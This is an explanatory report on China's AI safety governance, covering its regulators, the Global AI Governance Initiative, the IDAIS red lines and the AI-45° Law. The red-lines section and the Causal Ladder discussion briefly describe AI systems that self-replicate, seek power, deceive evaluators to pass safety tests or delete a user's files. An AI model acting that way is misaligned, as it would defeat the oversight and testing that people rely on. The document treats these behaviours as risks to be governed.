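# China's positions on AI safety governance and how they are promoted internationally

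## Who speaks for China on AI safety, and what the Chinese terms mean

China and the United States are the two main developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since October 2023, when Beijing announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, Chinese officials and scientists have offered other countries ideas on how to keep such models safe. Some of these ideas come from the government. A national standards committee has published a new edition of its AI risk framework every year since 2024, and in July 2026 an intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), was established in Shanghai. Other ideas come from state-backed laboratories. The best known of these is the "AI-45° Law", the principle that AI safety and AI capability should improve at the same rate.

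The people who speak for China on AI safety hold very different powers and disagree on some basic points. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a map of the agencies on both sides of the planned US-China talks, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in each country. In China's case, no single body both tests advanced models and gives orders. Ministries give the orders but mostly cannot test models, and the institutions that know how to test them have no power to give orders.

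### Who can decide and who can only propose

Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's seven highest leaders, set the direction on AI safety. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social goals for the following five years, adopted the aim of building a system for supervising AI safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out that the leadership did not specify which risks it meant. Leaders' speeches tend to be similarly broad. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and technology, said at Davos that development and safety do not contradict each other, and compared safety to the brakes of a car on a highway.

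The National People's Congress, China's legislature, is responsible for statutes. It put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have written a "Model Artificial Intelligence Law", but it has no legal force.

Abroad, people hear most often from the foreign ministry. In September 2026 its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China gives equal weight to AI development and security and wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). The ministry can negotiate and make diplomatic commitments, but according to Asia Society it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI at home. It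 relies on outside experts, notably an institute at Tsinghua University under the policy scholar Xue Lan. Diplomatic statements about global governance are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese developers must do.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has much more direct power over developers. A company cannot legally launch a model in China until it has filed the model with the CAC and the model meets the agency's standards. Sources disagree about which party body the CAC belongs under. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, places it directly under the party's Central Propaganda Department. Asia Society places it under a separate party commission on cyberspace, but says the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. The second account is more specific, but in both, the main AI regulator is close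 to the people who control information. Other government bodies also make AI rules. The industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures on AI ethics review in April 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, sits under the CAC and writes technical standards as well as the AI Safety Governance Framework, the risk document mentioned above. The third edition appeared on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's official release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), specialist agencies, research institutes and companies drafted it under CAC guidance. The framework is advisory, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect China to turn such advice into binding standards and rules much faster than the United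 States does. They cite standards for labelling AI-generated content that took effect within months of the first edition. The CAC has held back from new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that yearly updates of the framework keep the agency influential in the meantime.

The bodies below these can test AI systems, publish research and give advice, but they cannot require companies to follow the safety principles or danger thresholds they propose. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a government think tank that evaluates models and writes policy research. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) are state-backed research institutions that build and evaluate AI systems.

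In the United Kingdom and the United States, an AI safety institute (AISI) does much of this testing. An AISI is a government-backed organization that works to reduce risks from AI, often by examining advanced models. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), by Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, looks for Chinese equivalents and finds the work divided among institutions, with one handling research and evaluation, another standards, and a third international contacts. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions, has described itself since 2025 as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, but the network itself does not test models.

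Concordia AI is a non-state research group based in Beijing and Singapore. It publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, independently monitors risks from frontier models and brings Chinese and foreign specialists together. It has no authority, and its influence comes from joint work such as the risk management framework it published with Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025.

### One word for safety and security

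The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers generally use "safety" for things that may fail by themselves, such as aircraft, and "security" where they fear an attacker. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, from the Center for AI Policy, draws this distinction. A translator's choice between the two words changes what an English reader takes the text to be about.

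A national standard that took effect in November 2025 shows how the same Chinese term can be translated as "security" or "safety". The standard's own English title begins "Basic security requirements", but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The translators explained in a note that the standard mainly discusses accidents and unforeseen problems, and only secondarily deliberate abuse or sabotage.

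Neither "safety" nor "security" quite matches the meaning of *anquan* in the standard. An appendix lists 31 risks, the first of which is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Later entries include discrimination, violations of privacy and copyright, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Under this standard, a chatbot's call for an end to one-party rule is a failure of *anquan*, even if the chatbot has not malfunctioned in the ordinary English sense and nobody has attacked it. The list does not mention AI systems escaping human control or helping someone to build a biological weapon, which are central to what many foreign specialists mean by "AI safety".

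The standard also says developers should check a model using a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with no fewer than 50 for each political or discrimination risk and no fewer than 20 for each of the others. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. China Media Project concludes from this that the party's political security comes first, and that foreigners who hear "AI safety" and assume a shared concern are mistaken. The order of the list and the question quotas support the first conclusion, although discrimination gets the same quota as subversion. The second is too broad as a general rule, because Chinese officials also use *anquan* for the other dangers. Sheehan and Singer found both loss of human control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in TC260's 2025 framework.

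So the word alone doesn't show which danger a speaker means. Even TC260 translates the same two characters in two ways on the cover of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The newsletter ChinAI used both words when it translated a CAICT study as *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*.

*Misuse* means deliberately using AI to do harm, such as committing fraud with faked video. The computer scientist Zhang Bo separates misuse (*lanyong*, 滥用) from accidents (*wuyong*, 误用, literally "mistaken use") because he thinks misuse requires legal constraints and public scrutiny, while accidents require rigorous evaluation and supervision from research through to use.

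*Loss of control* is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Chinese officials apply the phrase to both everyday failures and catastrophes. In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes the policy as requiring developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, a much more modest goal than preventing human extinction.

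An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters (weights), so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Publishing the weights makes a model easier to inspect but practically impossible to recall. Before the Beijing company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, it said it would be unable to control how people modified them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026).

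### Three scientists, three views of the risk

Zhou Bowen, the director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed the AI-45° Law. He spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and later led AI work at the online retailer JD.com. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a study of public statements by Zhou and two of his peers, notes that he began discussing safety publicly fairly recently. He argues that researchers put far more effort into making AI capable than into making it safe, and that the two should advance together. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

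Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University and chairman of BAAI, has changed his emphasis over time. In 2015 he argued that no fundamental barrier prevents machines from surpassing the human brain, and he was hopeful about the result, though he conceded that humanity might meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six co-authors published one of the earliest substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches humans across most tasks). They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable "consciousness", by which they seem to have meant something like a system's ability to evade its overseers. In 2023 Huang signed an international open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. By 2025 he was saying that one should not blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness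 but build a stronger shield. Logogram finds these positions hard to reconcile and notes that BAAI has not produced much safety research to match them.

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978, worries most about the technology already in use. He regards current machine learning as fragile, opaque and hard to control, and wants a new generation of AI that combines it with explicit knowledge. In 2022 he said people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons, and saw deepfake fraud as the real threat. He has also warned about machines smarter than humans. He has a commercial interest in AI safety as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

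Zhou, Zhang and Huang disagree most sharply on whether control can keep pace with capability. Zhou's principle assumes that it can, given enough effort. Zhang thinks a more intelligent machine needs more freedom and initiative, so it cannot be wholly obedient. If he is right, each gain in safety becomes harder as capability rises, and equal progress on the two is much more demanding than it sounds. Huang has at some times favoured slowing the technology down and at others letting it advance while defences catch up. Others describe the danger more starkly. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing.

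Such statements may not fully reflect what the speakers believe, because Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines in public, and some may repeat a message on instruction. Logogram argues that they still have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled. It also doubts that the talk of risk is staged for foreigners, because most of the speeches it cites were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and were not promoted abroad. That inference seems reasonable, but it rests on three men whom Logogram picked partly because they speak up about safety. Their disagreements show that a range of views exists, but not how common each view is among Chinese researchers.

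### State policy, scientist's proposal or company practice

A useful test of any Chinese statement on AI safety is what would happen to a developer who ignored it. If the CAC could refuse the developer's filing, the statement is binding state policy. A speech by Xi or an edition of TC260's framework is a weaker form of state policy that shows what the authorities want and perhaps what they will later require. If nothing would happen, the statement is probably a proposal, whatever its title. The AI-45° Law is a proposal in this sense, since no legislature passed it.

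Job titles are a poor guide to who speaks for China on AI safety, because the same people and firms have several roles. DeepSeek was one of 17 companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024. It also helped draft the national standard that lists 31 risks, as did Zhang Bo's RealAI.

Company practice is what developers do, whether or not they are ordered to do it. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks for safety evaluation, as eWeek reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). This is evidence about one company and one model, and it would be evidence of state policy only if a regulator had required the delay.

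## From domestic rules to international proposals, 2023 to mid-2024

By the time Beijing began making proposals to other countries, it had three sets of rules for companies that offer AI services to the public. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion have had to register them with the CAC and let users turn off personalised recommendations. Rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers to label generated content that could mislead people and to check users' identities. The third set, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect on 15 August 2023 and covers services such as chatbots. Its stated purposes include the "healthy development" of the technology and national security, in Digital Policy Alert's translation. Providers must undergo a security review and register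 with the government. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) says officials relaxed a restrictive first draft after feedback from industry. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), they dropped fines for companies that ignored orders to correct violations but kept the threat of punishment and criminal investigation. By the spring of 2024, companies had registered at least 117 generative AI products.

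### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations forwarded it to the Secretary-General with a covering letter (United Nations, 2023). The Initiative has a preamble and eleven paragraphs of non-binding suggestions. In the official English version (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), the preamble urges all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security", where "security" translates *anquan*.

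China's position on sovereignty concerns *anquan* in its political sense. China wants AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order".

The document is sharpest on access to AI. In it, China says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that the technology should be publicly available under open-source terms. China also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text names no country, but the United States had been restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese diplomats can therefore cite the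 document both to support joint work on AI risks and to object to chip controls, including those that Washington justifies on security grounds.

Most of the safety content is in a single paragraph. It recommends testing AI systems according to their level of risk and managing them by tier and category. It also calls on developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Other paragraphs cover misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, caution in military uses, personal data, discrimination, ethics reviews and the use of AI to guard against AI risks. China did not define the risk levels, say who should do the testing, explain what should happen to a system that fails, or propose any limit on what developers may build.

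China also asked for developing countries to have more say in governing AI, and supported "discussions within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution. Supporting discussions is a small commitment, but the choice of venue matters because every country has a vote in the UN General Assembly, while a group of wealthy democracies can meet without China.

Officials quickly began promoting the Initiative. In early November 2023 Gao Lin, who headed the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, proposed using it as a guiding framework for technical standards and raising it in international exchanges, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. In July 2025 Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu still called it the "blueprint" for global AI governance (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025).

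### What China agreed to at Bletchley

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening. His remarks, as reported by Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK in *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), repeated the Initiative's points on risk-based testing and human control almost word for word. The Chinese delegation also pressed for more representation of developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

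China then joined 27 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The governments agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or not. They attributed this risk to misuse and to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might not do what people want. They were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them. The Initiative is less explicit about catastrophe and the most advanced models.

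The promises of action were much weaker. Governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and adopt their own risk-based policies, which could differ according to national circumstances. They would also support research on frontier AI safety. Under a separate statement by the summit's chair, *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), they would support an international scientific report on the subject led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The declaration has no capability limits, deadlines or inspections. It supports helping developing countries build their AI capacity, which China had asked for, but leaves out China's complaints about exclusive groups and coercive measures.

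China was also missing from the summit's second agreement. Ten governments, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on cooperation between governments and AI developers. The same ten governments and the EU issued a statement on the science of AI safety in Seoul in May 2024, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) published. China had joined the agreement on what the risks were, but neither of these narrower arrangements for dealing with them. The lists of participants don't show whether China declined or the others left it out.

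Concordia AI cited China's participation at Bletchley, its joint statement on AI with France in May 2024, and the opening of government talks with the United States in Geneva that month as signs of "growing convergence" among the major powers. That describes the diplomacy better than it describes China's rules. In its May 2024 report, Concordia AI also found that China had issued no new binding regulations on frontier AI in the previous six months. TC260's February 2024 security requirements for generative AI mentioned deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons as long-term risks, but contained no concrete measures against them.

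In an essay for a magazine that the CAC oversees, science minister Yin Hejun showed how flexible the official formula could be. He called for "equal emphasis on development and governance" while endorsing the idea that "development is the greatest security". If development is the best form of security, a country gains little by slowing it down for safety. The Initiative does not specify which of the two takes priority when they conflict.

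### The scientists' five red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where Chinese and foreign researchers and policy specialists agree joint statements on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio and Andrew Yao founded them with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The first meeting took place near Oxford on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. Russell argued there that developers should not build or deploy systems they could not show to be safe, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Later meetings took place in Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

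The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced a list of "red lines", dangers that AI must never reach. The phrase was already in use at the top of the Chinese government. Premier Li Qiang had talked about red lines for AI at Davos that January. The scientists spelled out five of them in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system should be unable to make copies of itself, or to make itself more capable, unless people expressly approve and take part. This includes building other systems at least as capable as itself.
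- **Power-seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
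- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception restrict what a system is *able* to do, so a laboratory could find a model in breach during a test, before it had harmed anyone. The line on power-seeking applies to what a system actually does. The ban on deception protects the other four, because a model that can hide its abilities can pass a safety test it should fail. But words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" don't set numerical thresholds for testers. The signatories acknowledged this gap and called for methods to make the lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them.

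They also proposed a way to enforce these limits. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. China's existing register would not be enough, because it covered services offered to the public, and a dangerous model can exist long before its developer offers it to anyone. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. An international audit would check each country's regulations, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. That last proposal is hard to reconcile with the Initiative, in which China insists on respect for national sovereignty and opposes barriers to the AI supply chain.

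The scientists wanted broad access to the benefits of AI, but they put safety first when the two aims conflicted and would have stopped some systems altogether. They also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Chinese public funding for such work was only beginning. Concordia AI reported that the National Natural Science Foundation of China was taking applications for its first projects on aligning AI with human values. One of the funding programmes was worth 3 million yuan (about $400,000), and two of its six research topics concerned safety.

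The organisers' overview, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 25 signatories of the Beijing statement, about half of them from China. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan came from Tsinghua, where Xue's institute advises the foreign ministry. Huang Tiejun, who had signed the call for a pause a year earlier, was one of three current or former BAAI leaders on the list. Industry signatories included the chief executives Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Tian Tian of RealAI, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang. The foreign signatories included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner.

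No serving Chinese official signed the statement, though Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, did. The company executives' signatures are evidence of their own views, and the statement does not bind their companies. The meeting still had some official backing. State-backed BAAI co-hosted it, and on the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). FAR.AI's own project organised the meeting, and its account does not name the officials or report any promise from them.

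### Access at the United Nations

The Chinese government's main project at the United Nations that spring was capacity building, or help with training, infrastructure and expertise so that poorer countries can use and govern AI. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) reports that Ambassador Fu Cong, introducing the resolution, said most people, especially in developing countries, had yet to benefit from AI.

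The resolution encourages richer countries to provide training, technical help and joint research centres, and to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". It excludes military AI and, like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, does not bind governments. It provides no new money, and the Secretary-General was to use the UN's existing budget to report on the difficulties developing countries face.

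The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States, according to New Atlas. *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), a Xinhua report in China Daily, described this as over 140 countries "saying yes" and as proof of China's "pivotal role". The wording helps explain the wide support. The resolution replaced the Initiative's attack on coercive measures with a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which the United States could accept without changing its export controls.

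Safety plays a smaller part in the Chinese text than in the first UN resolution on AI, which the United States proposed in March 2024 and China co-sponsored. Concordia AI found that the American text has provisions on testing and evaluation, reporting of misuse, risk management and tracing the origin of AI-generated content. The Chinese text repeats the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and includes the aim of minimising AI's risks, but its operative paragraphs contain no measures for testing models or keeping them under human control.

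### The Shanghai Declaration

Three days after the UN resolution, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference (WAIC), a Shanghai event held each July that is China's main venue for AI diplomacy. Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary, released the Shanghai Declaration there (TechNode, *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech*, 2024). The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English text, *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), repeatedly uses the words "we agree" but lists no signatories. It is therefore better evidence of what the Chinese hosts wanted than of what other governments had accepted.

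The declaration's five parts address development, safety, governance, public participation and social benefits. The development part covers access to research, fair distribution of AI infrastructure, avoiding "technical barriers" and equal rights for all countries. The safety part begins with data security and privacy, then covers testing by risk level, cybersecurity, disinformation and criminal misuse. It calls for AI systems that people can review, monitor and trace, with humans making the decisions. Although the officials in Beijing had reportedly welcomed the scientists' red lines four months earlier, the declaration does not forbid AI systems to replicate themselves, seek power or deceive their overseers, and it does not mention catastrophic harm.

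Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024), describes the declaration as a way to "extend and implement" the 2023 Initiative. The declaration adds passages on jobs, education and public consultation, but does much less to implement the Initiative. It still left countries to set up testing by risk level "in light of their national conditions", and did not define the levels or specify what should happen to a system that failed.

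## The AI-45° Law, 2024: what it says and whether it can be measured

The Shanghai Declaration called for trustworthy AI but did not explain how developers might build it. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a technical approach at the same conference on 4 July 2024. He told the plenary session that AI's capability was growing far faster than its safety, and that over the long run the two should advance together along a 45-degree line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper Zhou co-wrote with three others, developed the idea that December.

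The word "law" is a little misleading. A scientific law describes how things behave, whereas this one is Zhou's view of how AI should behave, and he complained that it did not. His Chinese name for the idea was the "AI-45° balance law" (平衡律), and the paper calls it a "guiding principle".

### Capability, safety and the diagonal

Zhou explained the idea with a two-axis chart, described in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* (郜, 叶 and colleagues, 2024), a report for Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News. The horizontal axis showed AI's technical capability, which was growing exponentially. The vertical axis showed safety, where Zhou placed techniques such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), safety labels, guardrails and evaluation. He called this work scattered, fragmented and applied after the fact, and said the imbalance had left AI development "lame" (跛脚). The English paper uses the corresponding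 term "crippled AI" for AI whose capability has outpaced its safety.

Each point on the chart represents the state of AI at one moment, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Along the 45-degree line, each unit gained in capability comes with a unit gained in safety. Short-term deviations from the line are acceptable. A red line marks off the dangerous region at the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low, and a yellow line before it serves as a warning.

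*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later position paper that Zhou co-authored, explains that the yellow line is a warning that capability has begun to outpace safety. It cites the scientists' IDAIS statements for the idea of red lines. The five red lines that the scientists agreed in Beijing rule out certain abilities altogether, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously. On a chart of this kind, however, a system with the same ability could stay out of the red region if its safety were high enough.

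The chart also combines two easily confused requirements, being on the line and moving parallel to it. If a hypothetical system scored 60 on capability and 30 on safety, and both scores rose by 40 points, safety would still be 30 points behind. Improving both at the same rate keeps a system on the line only if it is already there. Zhou believed that safety was far behind in 2024, in which case it would have to improve faster than capability for a time to reach the line.

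### The Causal Ladder

Zhou said there might be many technical routes to the 45-degree line, according to the organiser's press release, *Closure Ceremony of WAIC 2024*, published on Barchart. His laboratory's route is the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", which sorts safety methods into three layers. The name comes from the "ladder of causation" of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award partly for his work on the mathematics of cause and effect.

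Pearl's ladder ranks three kinds of question, which *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) sums up as seeing, doing and imagining. A barometer illustrates the difference:

- **Association (seeing).** How likely is a storm, given that the needle is low? In symbols this is P(Y | X), the probability of Y when one observes X. Past records are enough to answer it.
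- **Intervention (doing).** How likely is a storm if someone pushes the needle down by hand? This is P(Y | do(X)). The answer is "no more likely than before", because the needle does not cause storms, but records of needles and storms cannot show that by themselves.
- **Counterfactuals (imagining).** The needle was low and a storm came. Would the storm have come if the needle had been high? This requires a model of how the causes fit together.

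Yang and colleagues match each layer of their own ladder to one of these rungs.

The lowest layer, *Approximate Alignment*, corresponds to association. Its methods bring a model's answers roughly into line with human values. In supervised fine-tuning, for example, developers train a model further on sample requests paired with good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. The model learns which kinds of request go with which kinds of answer, so an attacker may get round this training by wording a request in an unfamiliar way. Sun and colleagues call such alignment static and correlation-based, and say it needs continual updates to withstand new tasks and attacks.

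The *Intervenable* layer corresponds to intervention. Zhou described its methods as ways to find out what causes an AI system's behaviour by intervening in it. In mechanistic interpretability, for instance, researchers study the internal workings of a neural network and can switch off one component to see whether a harmful answer disappears. If it does, the component helped cause the answer. Sun and colleagues also place human oversight in this layer, including the ability to halt a system whose outputs cross a threshold.

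The top layer, *Reflectable*, corresponds to counterfactuals. A system at this layer would examine the effects and possible risks of its own conduct while it worked. Zhou gave counterfactual reasoning as one example of a method. An AI agent that had deleted a customer's files could work out whether the files would have survived if it had asked permission first, and change its procedure accordingly.

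In July 2024 Zhou judged that most work was still at the first layer, with some attempts at the second.

The ladder is useful for sorting research, but the comparison with Pearl gives it some unwarranted authority. Pearl's rungs are mathematically distinct. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that a system that has seen only P(Y | X) cannot compute P(Y | do(X)) without additional causal knowledge. No comparable proof separates the three safety layers. A carefully fine-tuned model with no capacity for reflection could be safer in use than a reflective one, and a system that can predict the consequences of its own conduct is also better able to hide misconduct. Moving up the ladder therefore doesn't guarantee that a system becomes safer. Reflection is also a capability, so adding it may move a system to the right on Zhou's chart as well as upwards.

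### Sources and levels of trust

Yang and colleagues also distinguish between two sources of trustworthiness. *Endogenous* trustworthiness comes from the AI system's own design and training, while *exogenous* trustworthiness comes from external safeguards such as monitoring and human supervision. For example, training a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent is an endogenous protection, and a separate filter that deletes the explanation before the user sees it is an exogenous one.

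The distinction matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's filter. Safety that comes from training is part of the weights, though the user can try to train it away. In 2025 the laboratory built its idea of inherently safe AI around endogenous safety.

The paper then sets out five levels of trustworthiness, which are perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. They follow the growing range of things that people might trust an AI system to do. A medical system can illustrate them:

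1. **Perception:** it reads a scan correctly.
2. **Reasoning:** it draws a sound conclusion from the scan and the patient's history.
3. **Decision-making:** it recommends a treatment after weighing the risks.
4. **Autonomy:** it adjusts a drug dose overnight without a doctor present, and stays within the limits the doctors have set.
5. **Collaboration:** it works reliably with doctors, nurses and other AI systems.

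Failures at the lower levels carry upwards. If the system misreads the scan, good reasoning will not correct the recommendation. The levels differ from the three layers of the Causal Ladder, which sort methods, and from a later five-step ladder by Sun and colleagues, which divides reflection into three stages and puts mathematically verified safety at the top.

In the talk, Zhou had named four requirements for governance: strong technology, improvement of the whole development process, participation by many parties, and "agile governance", meaning rules that can change quickly as the technology does. These are sensible but very general, and in the newspaper's account, Zhou did not say which body should apply them or what should happen to a developer that fell behind.

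### Why the angle depends on the units

A 45-degree line requires a scale on both axes, and the paper gives no unit for either. The same progress can therefore fall above or below the line, depending on how one measures it.

In a hypothetical example, a developer releases a new model that answers 80 percent of a set of test questions correctly, up from 60 percent for the old one. The new model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, up from 90 percent.

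| | Old model | New model | Gain in percentage points | Error reduction in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (questions answered correctly) | 60% | 80% | 20 | 0.30 |
| Safety (harmful requests refused) | 90% | 99% | 9 | 1.00 |
| Slope (safety gain ÷ capability gain) | | | 0.45 | 3.3 |
| Angle | | | about 24° | about 73° |

Wrong answers fell from 40 to 20 percent, and failures to refuse fell from 10 to 1 percent. In percentage points, capability improved by 20 and safety by only 9, which puts the path well below the 45° line. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), capability improved by 0.30 and safety by 1, which puts the path well above the line.

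Both ways of counting are reasonable. If users send a million harmful requests, the old model complies with 100,000 of them and the new one with 10,000, so safety does not appear to be falling behind. But that may not reassure someone who cares about what the new model can do with those 10,000. An analyst can turn any path that rises to the right into a 45-degree line by stretching either axis.

If capability rises while safety falls, the path slopes downwards whatever units are used. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models apply human rights to people's real circumstances, includes a case of this. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher on capability than Gemini 3 Flash and only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm, a slope of about 0.18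 if a point means the same on both scales, which it may not. The Claude comparison therefore goes against the law more clearly than the Gemini one, at least for the kinds of harm this test covers.

Models can also reach the maximum score on a safety benchmark. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives a model 1 point for refusing a harmful request, half a point for an evasive answer and nothing for complying. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged 1.00. Their successors could be far more capable but could not score higher, so their path would be flat and under the law they would count as falling behind. Scores can also change when the questions do. The same DeepSeek R1 model scored 0.59 on the benchmark's 2024 questions and 0.45 on the updated ones.

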